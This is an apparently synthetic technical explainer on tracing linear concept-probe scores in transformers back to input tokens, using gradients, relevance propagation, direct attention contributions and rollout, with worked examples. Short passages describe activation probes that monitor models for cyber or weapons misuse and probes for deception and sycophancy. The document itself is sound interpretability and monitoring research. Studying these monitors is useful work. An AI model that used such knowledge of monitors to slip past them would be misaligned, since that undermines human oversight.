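# Tracing a linear concept direction back to earlier tokens with gradients and relevance propagation

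## Concept directions and token attribution in a transformer

A large language model predicts the next word by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, for each piece of text. Many human concepts, such as whether a passage is toxic, approving or true, correspond roughly to fixed directions in the space of these numbers. Anyone with access to the activations can therefore measure how much of a concept is present at some point in a text with a single dot product, regardless of what the model writes next. Token attribution divides a number that a model computes among the words of its input. Researchers mostly apply it to the model's predictions, but they can also apply it to the amount of a concept, to describe which earlier words put the concept there.

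### How a transformer moves information between words

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It then looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, in a table learned in training. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, each embedding has 2,304 entries.

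From there on, each position in the text has one running vector, which passes through the layers of the network in turn. Every layer has two parts, an attention layer followed by an MLP (a multilayer perceptron, the older kind of neural network), and each part computes something from the running vector and adds the result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Writing x_j for the residual stream at position j after some layer,

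x_j = embedding of token j + all attention outputs at j so far + all MLP outputs at j so far.

The residual stream is a sum, and a dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products. Any linear measurement of the stream therefore splits exactly into one part for the embedding and one part for each layer that has added something. Elhage and colleagues also point out that whatever a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

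The MLP takes the vector at one position, multiplies it by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It processes each position separately, so it cannot bring in information from other positions.

Before each attention layer and each MLP, the model also normalises the vector. The usual operation, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and many later models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that LayerNorm becomes a linear map plus a constant if we treat the divisor as fixed. Several attribution methods depend on this simplification.

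Attention is therefore the only route from one token to another. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harassment report that quotes an abusive message and then continues neutrally with the words "The platform". The embedding of "platform" contains nothing abusive. If the residual stream at that position still contains a toxicity signal, attention must have carried it there from the quotation, either directly or through an intermediate position.

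An attention layer consists of several heads, which run in parallel and each add their own output to the stream. A head has four learned matrices, W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O. Let t be the position that receives information, let j be any position up to and including t, and let z_t and z_j be the normalised residual vectors at the two. The head computes a query at t, and a key and a value at each j:

q_t = W_Q z_t,  k_j = W_K z_j,  v_j = W_V z_j.

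These are short vectors, often of 64 or 128 entries. The attention score between the two positions is the dot product of query and key, scaled down by the square root of their length d_k:

e_tj = (q_t · k_j) / √d_k.

A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to 1:

a_tj = exp(e_tj) / Σ_m exp(e_tm), with the sum running over all positions m up to t.

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Positions after t get no weight at all, since the model has to predict text it has not yet seen. Finally, the head multiplies each value by its weight and uses the output matrix W_O to bring the result back to the full width of the residual stream. What position t receives from position j through this head is therefore

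u_tj = a_tj W_O v_j,

and the head's whole output at t is the sum of u_tj over all j.

In this formula, queries and keys determine only a_tj, the *amount* that t takes from j, while the matrices W_V and W_O determine *what* it takes. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two factors are separable. With the weights a_tj held fixed, u_tj is a linear function of z_j, so one can calculate exactly how much each position supplied. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) use this split to trace a classifier's decision about how two named entities in a sentence are related back to single tokens. They warn that the result explains the classifier's decision and not the model's own computation.

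In the first layer, the vector at position j represents only token j. Twenty layers later, it also contains information that attention has brought there from earlier tokens. A large u_tj in a late layer therefore shows that information came from *position* j, but it takes further work to find which *token* it came from originally. Some methods stop at positions in that layer, while others trace the information back to the token embeddings.

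### Concept directions and concept scores

*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) describes the linear representation hypothesis as the idea that many abstract concepts, such as sentiment, grammatical number or harmfulness, are approximately linear directions in the residual stream. A positive coefficient along the direction indicates the concept, and a negative one indicates its opposite, if it has one. An early sign of this came from word vectors. Ferrando and colleagues recall the 2013 result that subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the one for "Madrid" and adding the one for "France" gives a vector close to the one for "Paris".

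To find a concept's direction, a researcher collects texts with and without the concept, runs the model on all of them, and saves each text's activation h at one chosen layer and position. There are two common ways to compute the direction from these activations.

One way to find a concept direction is to train a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts the label from the activation h. Training a logistic probe adjusts a vector w and an offset b until 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))) is close to 1 for texts with the concept and close to 0 for the others. The boundary between the two predictions is a flat surface in activation space, and w is the direction perpendicular to it. Probes have been a standard tool in language research for about a decade. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews what they can and cannot establish. The main reservation is that a probe can detect information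 that the model doesn't use.

The other way involves no training. It sets w = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average activation of the texts with the concept and μ₀ is the average of those without it.

The difference of means and a logistic probe generally give different directions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) explain how they are related in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. The difference of means does not account for the spread of activations within each class. Correcting for that spread gives the Fisher discriminant, Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀), where Σ is the covariance within the classes. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, a logistic probe would give this same direction with unlimited data. With fewer examples than dimensions, which is common, the probe's direction can differ from both.

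The choice of concept direction can change a token's measured contribution even when the model's computation is the same. Suppose activations have only two entries, the class means differ by (1, 1), and the variance within each class is 4 along the first entry and 1 along the second, with no correlation between them. The difference of means is (1, 1), while the Fisher direction is (0.25, 1) up to scale. If an earlier token causes a head to add (1, 0) at the position of interest, that token contributes 1 along the difference of means but only 0.25 along the Fisher direction.

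Either way the outcome is a concept direction w, and the concept score of a text is

s = w · h,

where h is the residual stream at the chosen layer and at the readout position, the token position where one takes the measurement. The choice of layer, position and offset affects what the score means, but a common default is the last token of the text, which is the only one whose residual stream can draw on everything before it. Sadeghi and Becker compared this with taking the maximum over all tokens, and reading at the last token separated the classes better for both truthfulness and sentiment, in all three of the models they tried.

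Palit and colleagues derived a toxicity direction from ParaDetox, a dataset that pairs toxic sentences with detoxified rewrites, so that the topic stays the same and the toxicity changes. They took 5,000 texts of each kind, set a fifth aside for validation, and recorded the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B at the last token. Their w is the difference between the two class means, rescaled to length one. At layer 22, where the score of toxic texts rises most steeply, the prompts in their experiments had an average score of about 102.5. A classifier at that layer correctly classified 90.0% of the validation texts, but it used a version of the direction corrected for within-class scatter rather than w.

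The score of 102.5 is hard to interpret on its own because activations differ in size between models. In a second model, Llama-3.2-1B, the corresponding score was 0.43, although the validation accuracy was nearly the same at 90.9%. A concept score is comparable only with other scores from the same model, layer and direction. In practice, people judge it against a threshold, such as the midpoint between the average scores of the two classes.

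### What a token attribution is

A token attribution assigns each input token a share of one number that the model computed for a text, called the target. When the target is the concept score, a positive share means the token raised the score, and a negative share means the token lowered it. In the harassment report, most of the toxicity score should ideally go to the quoted insult and very little to "The platform". Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes on attribution include a similar check for grammar. If a probe detects a plural subject, the attribution should highlight the plural noun.

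When tokens interact, there may be no single correct way to divide the concept score among them. Suppose an insult consists of two words, each harmless on its own, and the concept score is 10 when both are present and 0 otherwise. Deleting either word lowers the score by 10, so scoring by deletion gives each word 10, for a total of 20. A method that requires the shares to add up to the score has to give them less, for example 5 each. Both results are valid, because the first measures the effect of removing each word and the second divides the score between them. Much of the disagreement between attribution methods comes from differences like this in what they measure.

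The methods fall into three families. The first starts from the target and works backwards through the network. The gradient of s with respect to a token's embedding measures how fast the score would change if that embedding changed slightly, and a single backward pass computes it for all tokens. Multiplying the gradient by the embedding converts this sensitivity into the token's share of the score. Gradients can mislead where the network's response has flattened out, because an essential input can have a gradient near zero there. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging gradients along a path from a reference input, chosen to represent "no information", to the actual input. Layer-wise relevance propagation also runs backwards, but it passes down the value of the target itself, dividing it among the inputs of each layer by fixed rules that keep the total constant.

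The second family of methods removes something and measures the change. The simplest version deletes or masks one token, reruns the model and records the drop in s, which is that token's leave-one-out score. A finer version keeps the text intact and blocks attention from one position to another. The main advantage of these methods is that they are real experiments on the model. However, they are slow because each token needs a separate run, and a sentence with a missing token may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case part of the change comes from the unusual input.

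The third family measures the *size of what one position sends* to another, usually as the length of u_tj. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* because people had been treating the attention weight a_tj by itself as a measure of importance. In BERT, an earlier transformer from Google, the separator tokens that mark the end of a passage receive large weights, but Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors those weights multiply are so short that the tokens contribute almost nothing. Computing the lengths takes little compute because it requires neither a backward pass nor a second run. However, the length of u_tj doesn't depend on a target, so it is the same for toxicity as for grammar.

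### The question a monitor leaves open

Commercial systems now use concept scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that look for attempts to misuse Google's Gemini models for cyberattacks, and reports that its findings informed probes now used in the public versions. Probes are cheap because the model computes its activations anyway, whereas having a second language model read every conversation could double the expense. The simplest probe in the paper averages w · x_j over all positions j in the prompt. If a probe's output exceeds a threshold, the system can intervene before the model continues. The probes in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) run on each token in turn and can raise an alarm in the middle of a response.

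Some of these alarms are false. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) found that existing probes for detecting requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons often rely on a few high-scoring tokens. A biologist discussing ordinary work uses many of the same terms as someone with bad intentions, so a probe that responds to those terms can flag the biologist too.

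Whoever reviews such an alarm needs to know what set it off. Plotting the score at every token shows where the concept is present, which may not be where it came from. In the harassment report, the score could be high at "platform", an innocent word that comes after the abuse, because attention has carried the concept forward. The reviewer then has to find out which of the earlier tokens, perhaps several thousand of them, caused the high score.

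## Using a concept score as the target instead of an output logit

Attribution methods usually start from a logit, the model's score for one possible next token. If the model continues the harassment report with "removed", tracing back from that word's logit leads to the words that made "removed" likely. Those words may have little to do with why the activation at "platform" contains toxicity. Starting from the concept score instead takes only a small change to the procedure, but it requires several decisions that are already fixed when the target is a logit.

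### The exact target

To produce logits, a transformer normalises the residual stream after its last layer and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit of a token is therefore a dot product between its row of W_U and the normalised vector at the current position. A concept score has the same form, but uses the concept direction w in place of that row and takes the vector from a chosen layer L:

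s = w · h, where h is the residual stream after layer L at the readout position t.

Layers above L do not affect s because they run after it is measured, so the forward pass can stop at layer L. Positions after t do not affect s either, because attention at each position uses only that position and earlier ones.

A gradient method starts with the derivative of the target with respect to the activation it is computed from. Since s is linear in h, that derivative is w for any text. The derivative is zero at every other position in layer L. The backward pass therefore starts with w at position t and continues down to the token embeddings.

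Relevance propagation starts from the products w_i h_i, which add up to the target score. If w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (5, −1), a gradient method starts from w, while relevance propagation starts from (3, −0.8), which adds up to the score of 2.2.

Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) worked out how to carry a linear target back through an attention head. Their targets are combinations of logits, such as the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he", but the algebra is the same for a concept score, except that W_U drops out. With attention weights held fixed, the part of s that a head copies from position j is

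w · u_tj = a_tj (w′ · z_j), with w′ = W_Vᵀ W_Oᵀ w.

The new vector w′ is the direction that the head converts into w. It can differ greatly from w, so a source position may supply much of the concept score even if the original probe would detect nothing there. If the signal passed through two heads in succession, a second multiplication of the same kind gives the direction to look for one step further back. Dunefsky and Cohan handle MLPs with a linear approximation around a chosen input. They found that ignoring LayerNorm hardly changed the resulting directions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998 in their tests. But the size of the contribution still depends on the normalisation, so LayerNorm matters for any method whose shares have to add up.

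### Choices that change the answer

Probe accuracy may not be enough to choose the layer for the concept score, because several layers can be almost equally accurate. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, trained probes on the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false claim. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a random text with the behaviour scores higher than a random text without it. The best layer was 12 for deception, 20 for high-stakes situations and 19 for sycophancy, but the AUROC for deception was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20.

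Palit and colleagues also point out that a layer can be accurate only because the residual stream still carries a concept from earlier layers. They choose the layer where the average score of texts with the concept rises most from one layer to the next, provided its accuracy is close to the peak. In Gemma-2-2B, this gives layer 22 for toxicity, 21 for sentiment, 15 for reasoning and 14 for truthfulness. This rule seems better suited to attribution, although it will miss a concept that builds up gradually. Whatever the rule, w has to come from the same layer as h, and a target in an early layer excludes anything that later attention layers bring to the readout position.

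A probe may read a single token or combine many. If it averages the scores of n positions, the backward pass starts from w/n at each of them. If it takes the highest score, the backward pass starts from w at that score's position only. Bajwa and Poesio also tested a probe that learns how much weight to give each token. Those weights depend on the activations, so the target is no longer linear, and its gradient includes a term for how the weights change with the activations. Holding the weights fixed removes that term.

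No single way of combining token positions was best for every behaviour. On high-stakes conversations unlike the training data, probes that used every token had AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77, compared with 0.69 for probes that used only the last token. For sycophancy, the best probe used only the last token, probably because the replies followed a template and differed mainly in the final word.

Averaging the concept score over positions can give words near the start of a text more attribution than similar words near the end, because early words have more later positions to influence. If attention copies a toxic word's signal to twenty later positions, the averaged target includes the signal at the word itself and at all twenty copies.

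Many logistic probes, including those of Bajwa and Poesio, operate on standardised activations, where each entry has its mean m_i subtracted and is then divided by its standard deviation σ_i. If the probe's weights are v_i, the direction in the model's own units is w_i = v_i/σ_i. Starting the backward pass from v instead of w would exaggerate the entries that vary most.

The standardisation and the probe's bias also add a constant to the score, which changes what the shares should add up to but not the gradient. The constant doesn't depend on any token, so it makes sense to leave it out and attribute w · h alone.

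The score is also a better target before the sigmoid turns it into a probability p. The sigmoid multiplies every token's gradient by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p = 0.99, so the gradients shrink as the probe becomes more confident. For a probe with several classes, the target can be the contrast between two of them. Popovič and Färber multiply each input to their probe by the difference between the two classes' weights and add up the products.

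When the concept direction is a difference of means, a score of zero has no special meaning, because both class averages can lie on the same side of zero. In Gemma-2-2B, the reasoning score averaged −21.4 over the test prompts. Palit and colleagues take this to mean that the probe detects an absence of reasoning, but the sign alone does not establish that. The score would have to be compared with the averages of the two classes.

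Subtracting a reference activation μ, such as the average over neutral texts, gives the target a more useful zero:

s − w · μ = w · (h − μ).

Suppose a text scores 102 for toxicity and neutral texts average 80. Subtracting that average leaves 22 to explain, instead of a total that is mostly common to all texts. The gradient at h is still w, since μ is a constant, but relevance propagation now starts from the products w_i(h_i − μ_i).

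The reference can also come from a paired prompt. Bajwa and Poesio reuse a design in which the system prompt describes the assistant as either "honest" or "deceptive", and the assistant then begins the same true statement about Pluto in both versions. Any difference in the deception score at the end of the statement must come from the changed words in the system prompt, so pairs like this are useful for checking an attribution method.

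### Where the probe fires, where attention reads and where the signal began

A heatmap that colours each word by its "contribution" to a concept can show three different quantities.

The simplest quantity is the probe's score at each token, w · h_j. Bajwa and Poesio built an interface that shows this score for every token in a pasted conversation, as a heatmap of where the probe fires. In their deception pairs, the probe is applied only to the words of the statement about Pluto, so the heatmap would leave out the system prompt, where the two versions first differ.

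Gradients do not necessarily avoid this problem. In *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021) trained classifiers on the average of BERT's token vectors at each layer. They then scored each token by the dot product of its vector with the gradient of the classifier's output. All tokens share the same gradient, so with a linear probe each score is w · h_j multiplied by a common factor. When the task was to estimate sentence length, the full stop and BERT's separator token contributed most in the higher layers. Every word adds to a sentence's length, so the length cannot have come from the full stop alone. Mohebbi and colleagues therefore concluded that these tokens *retain* information about position.

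A second quantity, the direct contribution w · u_tj, measures how much of the score one attention layer copied from each source position. To trace their classifier's decision this way, Popovič and Färber keep the normalisation factors from the original run and apply them to each position's contribution separately, so that the contributions still sum to the total.

Finally, an attribution can continue down to the embeddings and give each *input token* its share. Only this identifies where the signal originated.

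In the harassment report, the three could all be different tokens. Suppose an early head copies toxicity from the quoted insult to the closing quotation mark, and a head in layer 20 copies it from there to "platform". The probe then fires at "platform", the source position for the layer 20 head is the quotation mark, and the signal originated in the insult. A reviewer would want to know about the insult, while someone studying the layer 20 head would be more interested in the quotation mark.

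### Hidden targets in image models

Researchers working on image models have been attributing hidden concepts to earlier parts of the network for several years. *Decompose the Model* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2024) extended integrated gradients to pairs of concepts in different layers of ResNet50, an image classifier. The method scales an earlier layer's activations from zero to their actual values and measures how strongly the later layer points along the target concept, summed over all positions in the image. This sum is the concept score used as the target, and the result is the earlier concept's share of it. The attribution ends at a hidden layer, not at the input.

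*FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) introduces a network in which the contributions of the pixels add up exactly to the activation of a hidden concept such as "wheel". The sum is exact because every layer multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input, and adds no bias. Existing language models do not have this structure, so an exact sum requires approximations or special rules.

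*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar method whose target is the score of a class, such as "dog", instead of a concept score. As relevance propagates backward, the method sets it to zero for every unit in a chosen layer except one that detects, say, fur. The resulting map shows which pixels supported "dog" by way of fur. If the network detected fur but did not use it to recognise the dog, the map would be blank, whereas an attribution of the fur activation itself would still highlight the animal's coat.

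*Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) demonstrates this difference in a simulated network for DNA sequences. A statistical test on the units' activations found the informative units whether or not the network used them, while the same test on the units' relevance to the output found only the ones it used. A concept score is also based on activations, so attributing it explains why the concept is present but not whether the model acts on it.

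### Concept-Targeted Attribution

Concept-Targeted Attribution (Palit and colleagues, August 2026) is the most direct test of a concept target in language models. The method builds an *attribution graph*, a map of how parts of the model influence each other and a final target. Palit and colleagues compared graphs built from the concept score with graphs built from the next-token logit for the same prompts.

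MLPs are hard to trace because each neuron usually responds to several unrelated things. The method therefore replaces them with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce their outputs from a small number of active features. Each feature responds to some pattern in the residual stream and adds fixed vectors to the MLP outputs of its own and later layers. With attention weights and normalisation factors frozen, the method can calculate each feature's influence on later features and on the target. The graph keeps the features that together account for 80% of the effect.

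Some features appeared only in the concept graph, some only in the logit graph, and some in both. Palit and colleagues removed each group in turn on 50 prompts per concept, recording the concept score and how often the most likely next token changed. The results for Gemma-2-2B were as follows, with the share of changed tokens in brackets:

| Concept | Original score | Without concept-only features | Without logit-only features | Without shared features |
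|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

Removing about 190 concept-only features reduced the toxicity score by 60% without changing the next token for any prompt. Removing about 350 logit-only features changed the next token for every prompt but left the score almost the same. Attribution from the logit would therefore have missed many of the features that produced the toxicity score.

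The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the concept-only features reduced the score by just 29% and changed a quarter of the next tokens. Removing the shared features reduced the score by 93%, so most of it depended on features that the model also used to predict the next token.

In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the roughly 11 concept-only features for truthfulness changed the score of 0.11 by only about 0.001. The probe was correct only 55.2% of the time, barely better than guessing, so there was little to explain with the graph.

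Another result from Llama-3.2-1B is harder to reconcile with the method: removing the concept-only features for sentiment moved the score from −0.47 to +2.40. The new score is about five times as far from zero as the old one, although Palit and colleagues describe the change as a reduction in magnitude. Removing a feature also changes what later layers compute, so the effect can be quite different from subtracting that feature's share of the score.

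The small effect of logit-only features on the concept score is less informative than it appears, because the logit graph can include features from layers above the probe, and removing those could not change the score. The paper does not report how many of the logit-only features were in those layers, or compare the result with removing the same number of random features. The effect of the concept-only features is better evidence, because the features that produce a score could also have determined the next token, but for toxicity they evidently did not.

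Some features were easy to interpret. Two first-layer features dominated the toxicity graphs, each present in about half of the prompts. One responded to insults about mental ability and the other to expletives and slurs. But the most informative sentiment feature responded almost equally to positive and negative film reviews, so it probably detected the style of a review.

Palit and colleagues also found that the shape of a graph predicted the probe's accuracy. The rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.91 across concepts and layers in Gemma-2-2B, but 0.34 within single concepts in Llama-3.2-1B, with a confidence interval that included zero. In one representative prompt for each concept, the feature overlap between the graphs of neighbouring layers settled at about 90% from the intermediate layers onwards, so for these prompts moving the target by one layer would not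 have changed the explanation much.

The nodes in these graphs are transcoder features. Each feature is active at a particular position, but Palit and colleagues report only which features produced the score and do not divide it among the words of the prompt. A first-layer feature for slurs nearly identifies a word, while a feature in layer 14 could combine information from the whole text.

### A worked example

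A single attention head with three source tokens is enough to compare token attributions by hand. The tokens are "Marlowe", "dreadful" and "film", from a review of a film about the detective Philip Marlowe. The concept is negative sentiment, and the readout position comes directly after the three tokens.

The example uses two-entry activations and w = (1, 0), so the first entry measures negative sentiment and the second measures something unrelated. The values below are the vectors W_O v_j, which the head multiplies by its attention weights.

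| Source token | Attention score | Attention weight | Value along w | Value across w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlowe | ln 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 6 |
| dreadful | ln 3 | 0.3 | 4 | 0 |
| film | ln 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

The logarithms keep the softmax simple. Their exponentials are 5, 3 and 2, which add up to 10, so the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The head's output is

h = 0.5 × (0, 6) + 0.3 × (4, 0) + 0.2 × (1, 1) = (1.4, 3.2),

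and the concept score is s = w · h = 1.4.

To keep the arithmetic short, there is only one layer, with no MLP, normalisation or probe bias, and the readout position adds nothing of its own. With one layer, each source position contains information only about its own token, so attributing the score to source positions is the same as attributing it to input tokens. Any disagreement between methods must therefore come from how they treat attention weights and values.

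"Marlowe" receives the most attention and has the longest value vector, but that vector has no component along w. "Marlowe" could be the most important word for a different target. Suppose the logit of a next token such as "detective" depended only on the second entry of h. That logit would be 3.2, and "Marlowe" would contribute 3.0 of it with attention weights held fixed.

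## Attention weights, values and attention times gradient

In the film review, the attention head puts half of its attention weight on "Marlowe", although the name adds nothing to the negative-sentiment score. A position's share of the score depends on both its attention weight and how far its value vector points along w.

### The direct contribution

The readout position t stays the same in what follows, so A_j can stand for the attention weight a_tj. Let V_j be the component along w of the vector that the head would deliver if it gave position j all of its attention:

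V_j = w · W_O v_j.

The head's actual output is the sum of A_j W_O v_j over all positions j up to t. Its dot product with w is the head's part of the concept score:

F = Σ_j A_j V_j.

Each term A_j V_j is the direct contribution of position j. In the worked example, V_j is 0 for "Marlowe", 4 for "dreadful" and 1 for "film", so the direct contributions are 0, 1.2 and 0.2. They add up to F = 1.4, the whole score in this one-head model.

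In a real model, summing A_j V_j over a layer's heads gives each position's contribution through that layer. These contributions add up to the layer's output along w, which may be only a small part of s.

A backward pass gives the same numbers. If A_j rises slightly while the other weights stay as they are, F rises at the rate V_j, so

A_j × ∂F/∂A_j = A_j V_j.

Attention times gradient equals the direct contribution when nothing lies between the head and the readout. This holds for the last attention layer if one measures s just before the next MLP. If one measures s after that MLP, the gradient also includes the MLP's effect on the copied vector.

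For earlier layers, the two quantities can differ greatly because the gradient of s with respect to the head's output is some vector g instead of w. Attention times gradient then becomes A_j (g · W_O v_j), which estimates the copied vector's full effect on s through later layers, while the direct contribution counts only what stayed unchanged in the residual stream.

Such an estimate is only a linear approximation, but there is some evidence that it tracks the effects of real interventions. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) scored whole attention heads in translation models using gradients with respect to their attention weights. The scores correlated with the effect of modifying each head directly and took over 96% less computation.

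Direct contributions also change if the same vector is added to every value, as some models, such as GPT-2, do with a bias. Since the attention weights add up to 1, the head outputs the full bias wherever it attends, but the formula still divides it among the positions in proportion to their weights. If the bias added 10 along w in the worked example, the direct contributions would become 5, 4.2 and 2.2, and "Marlowe" would come first. It is therefore better to subtract the bias from every V_j and report it separately.

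### The gradient before the softmax

A model can't raise one attention weight on its own, because the weights have to add up to 1. It can only change the attention scores e_j that go into the softmax. Raising e_j changes A_j at the rate A_j(1 − A_j) and every other weight A_k at the rate −A_j A_k. Adding up the effects on F gives

∂F/∂e_j = A_j(1 − A_j)V_j − Σ_{k≠j} A_j A_k V_k = A_j(V_j − F).

The new term in this formula is −A_j F. It accounts for the attention that position j takes away from all the others.

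| Source token | A_j | V_j | Direct contribution A_j V_j | Score gradient A_j(V_j − F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlowe | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.70 |
| dreadful | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.78 |
| film | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.08 |

"Marlowe" now has a large negative value because any attention it gains comes partly from "dreadful". If its attention score rises by 0.1, its weight goes from 0.5 to about 0.525 and F falls from 1.40 to 1.33, close to the 0.07 drop the gradient predicts.

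The negative value for "film" is less obvious, because "film" adds 0.2 to the score. But its value along w is 1, while the attention-weighted average of the other two tokens is 1.5, so moving attention to "film" lowers the score.

The score gradients always add up to zero, so they can't serve as shares of the concept score. Each gradient depends on the difference between V_j and F, the head's attention-weighted average of the values. Adding a constant to every V_j adds the same constant to F, so the gradients don't change.

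In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) derive this formula for a hidden direction. They call A_j a "routing gate" and V_j − F the "marginal utility" of a position. They study CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can mistake a cat for a goose if someone writes "Goose" on the picture. They draw random directions in each head's output space and use the score gradients to find heads that respond mainly to written words. Reweighting or switching off those heads made the model harder to fool.

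The same expression appears in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (2025), with the training loss in place of the concept score. Gradient descent raises the attention scores of positions whose values would reduce the loss by more than the current average does.

The score gradient badly understates each position's contribution when several positions carry the same evidence. Suppose a text repeats an insult, and the head gives each copy a weight of 0.45 and a neutral word the remaining 0.1. If V_j is 4 for each copy and 0 for the neutral word, then F = 3.6. Each copy contributes 1.8 directly, but its score gradient is only 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.18, because raising the attention to one copy mostly takes attention from the other and F hardly changes.

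Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this effect attention self-repair. They make the reason easy to see by writing the gradient as a sum over pairs:

∂F/∂e_j = A_j Σ_{k≠j} A_k(V_j − V_k).

If every position with a substantial weight has the same V, all the large terms in the gradient vanish. Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every language model they tested. Their correction recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass. This evens out the weights, so positions with different values count for more and the gradient no longer vanishes.

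The direct contribution is better than the score gradient for showing a reviewer which words supplied a toxicity score, because it still shows an insult's contribution when the insult is repeated. The score gradient is more useful for asking what would happen if the head attended to other positions, and it is closely related to the effect of blocking a position.

Neither quantity explains why the head attended to the positions it did. A_j V_j assigns no credit to whatever determined the query and the keys. The score gradient measures sensitivity to e_j, but one has to propagate it back through the query and the key to reach the tokens that determined e_j.

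### Combining heads and layers

Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers to cover the whole model. It averages the weights over the heads of each layer, adds the identity matrix to represent the residual stream, and multiplies the resulting matrices. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, point out that the result is the same for every target. Rollout also does not distinguish evidence for the target from evidence against it. In the film review, it would rank "Marlowe" first for any concept.

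Their solution was to weight the attention by gradients. The 2020 method multiplies the gradient of each attention weight by a relevance score from layer-wise relevance propagation. A simpler version followed in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021), which uses the attention weight itself. For each layer, it computes

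Ā = average over heads of (A ⊙ ∂y/∂A)⁺,

where y is the target, ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry, and the superscript + sets negative entries to zero. A matrix R begins as the identity, and each layer in turn updates it:

R ← R + Ā R.

The second term carries forward the scores that each source position has already accumulated from earlier positions. After the last layer, the row of R for the position that feeds the classifier contains a score for every input token.

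Explaining a concept score instead of a logit takes few changes. The target y becomes s, the product stops at layer L, and the token relevance scores come from the row for the readout position t. If the probe averages over many positions, their rows can be averaged too. Clipping removes negative contributions, so finding the tokens that lowered the concept score requires reversing the sign of w.

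The scale of w also causes a less visible problem. In the harassment report, toxicity reaches "platform" from the insult through the closing quotation mark. Suppose this signal makes up the whole concept score of 0.5. With one head per layer and the later attention weights held fixed, attention times gradient is 0.5 for each of the two steps. The update rule then gives the quotation mark 0.5 and the insult 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

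If w is four times as long, the concept score is 2 and both steps have a value of 2. The quotation mark then gets 2 and the insult gets 2 × 2 = 4, so the ranking of the two tokens reverses even though only the unit of measurement has changed.

This happens because attention times gradient already measures an effect on the final target, and the rollout multiplies several such effects together. The contribution of a two-step path grows with the square of w's length, and that of a three-step path with its cube. Unlike the scale of a logit, which the model fixes, the scale of a concept direction is a convention. Setting w's length to one does not solve the problem, because activations differ in size between models. A rollout could therefore give indirect paths a lot of weight in a model with large activations and almost none in a model with small ones. For models that process images and text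 separately, Chefer and colleagues subtract the identity part from the accumulated matrix and divide each row by its sum. Concept scores seem to need a similar normalization.

*LeGrad* (2024) takes a simpler approach for image models by treating each layer separately. Its target, the dot product of a layer's own output with the direction for a class or a text prompt, closely resembles a concept score. It takes the gradient of that score with respect to the layer's attention weights, discards negative values, and averages the resulting maps over all layers. Because it does not multiply effects together, the length of the direction changes only the overall scale. However, *LeGrad* does not multiply the gradient by the attention weight, so in the film review it would give 0, 4 and 1, which are the values V_j rather than the contributions.

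Averaging over heads is also a weakness. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) show that heads differ greatly in how useful their weights are for attribution. They instead learn one coefficient per head by removing random parts of many texts and recording how the probability of the model's answer changes. Once the coefficients are learned, the method needs no removals for a new text, and it was about as accurate as methods that repeat the removals for every text.

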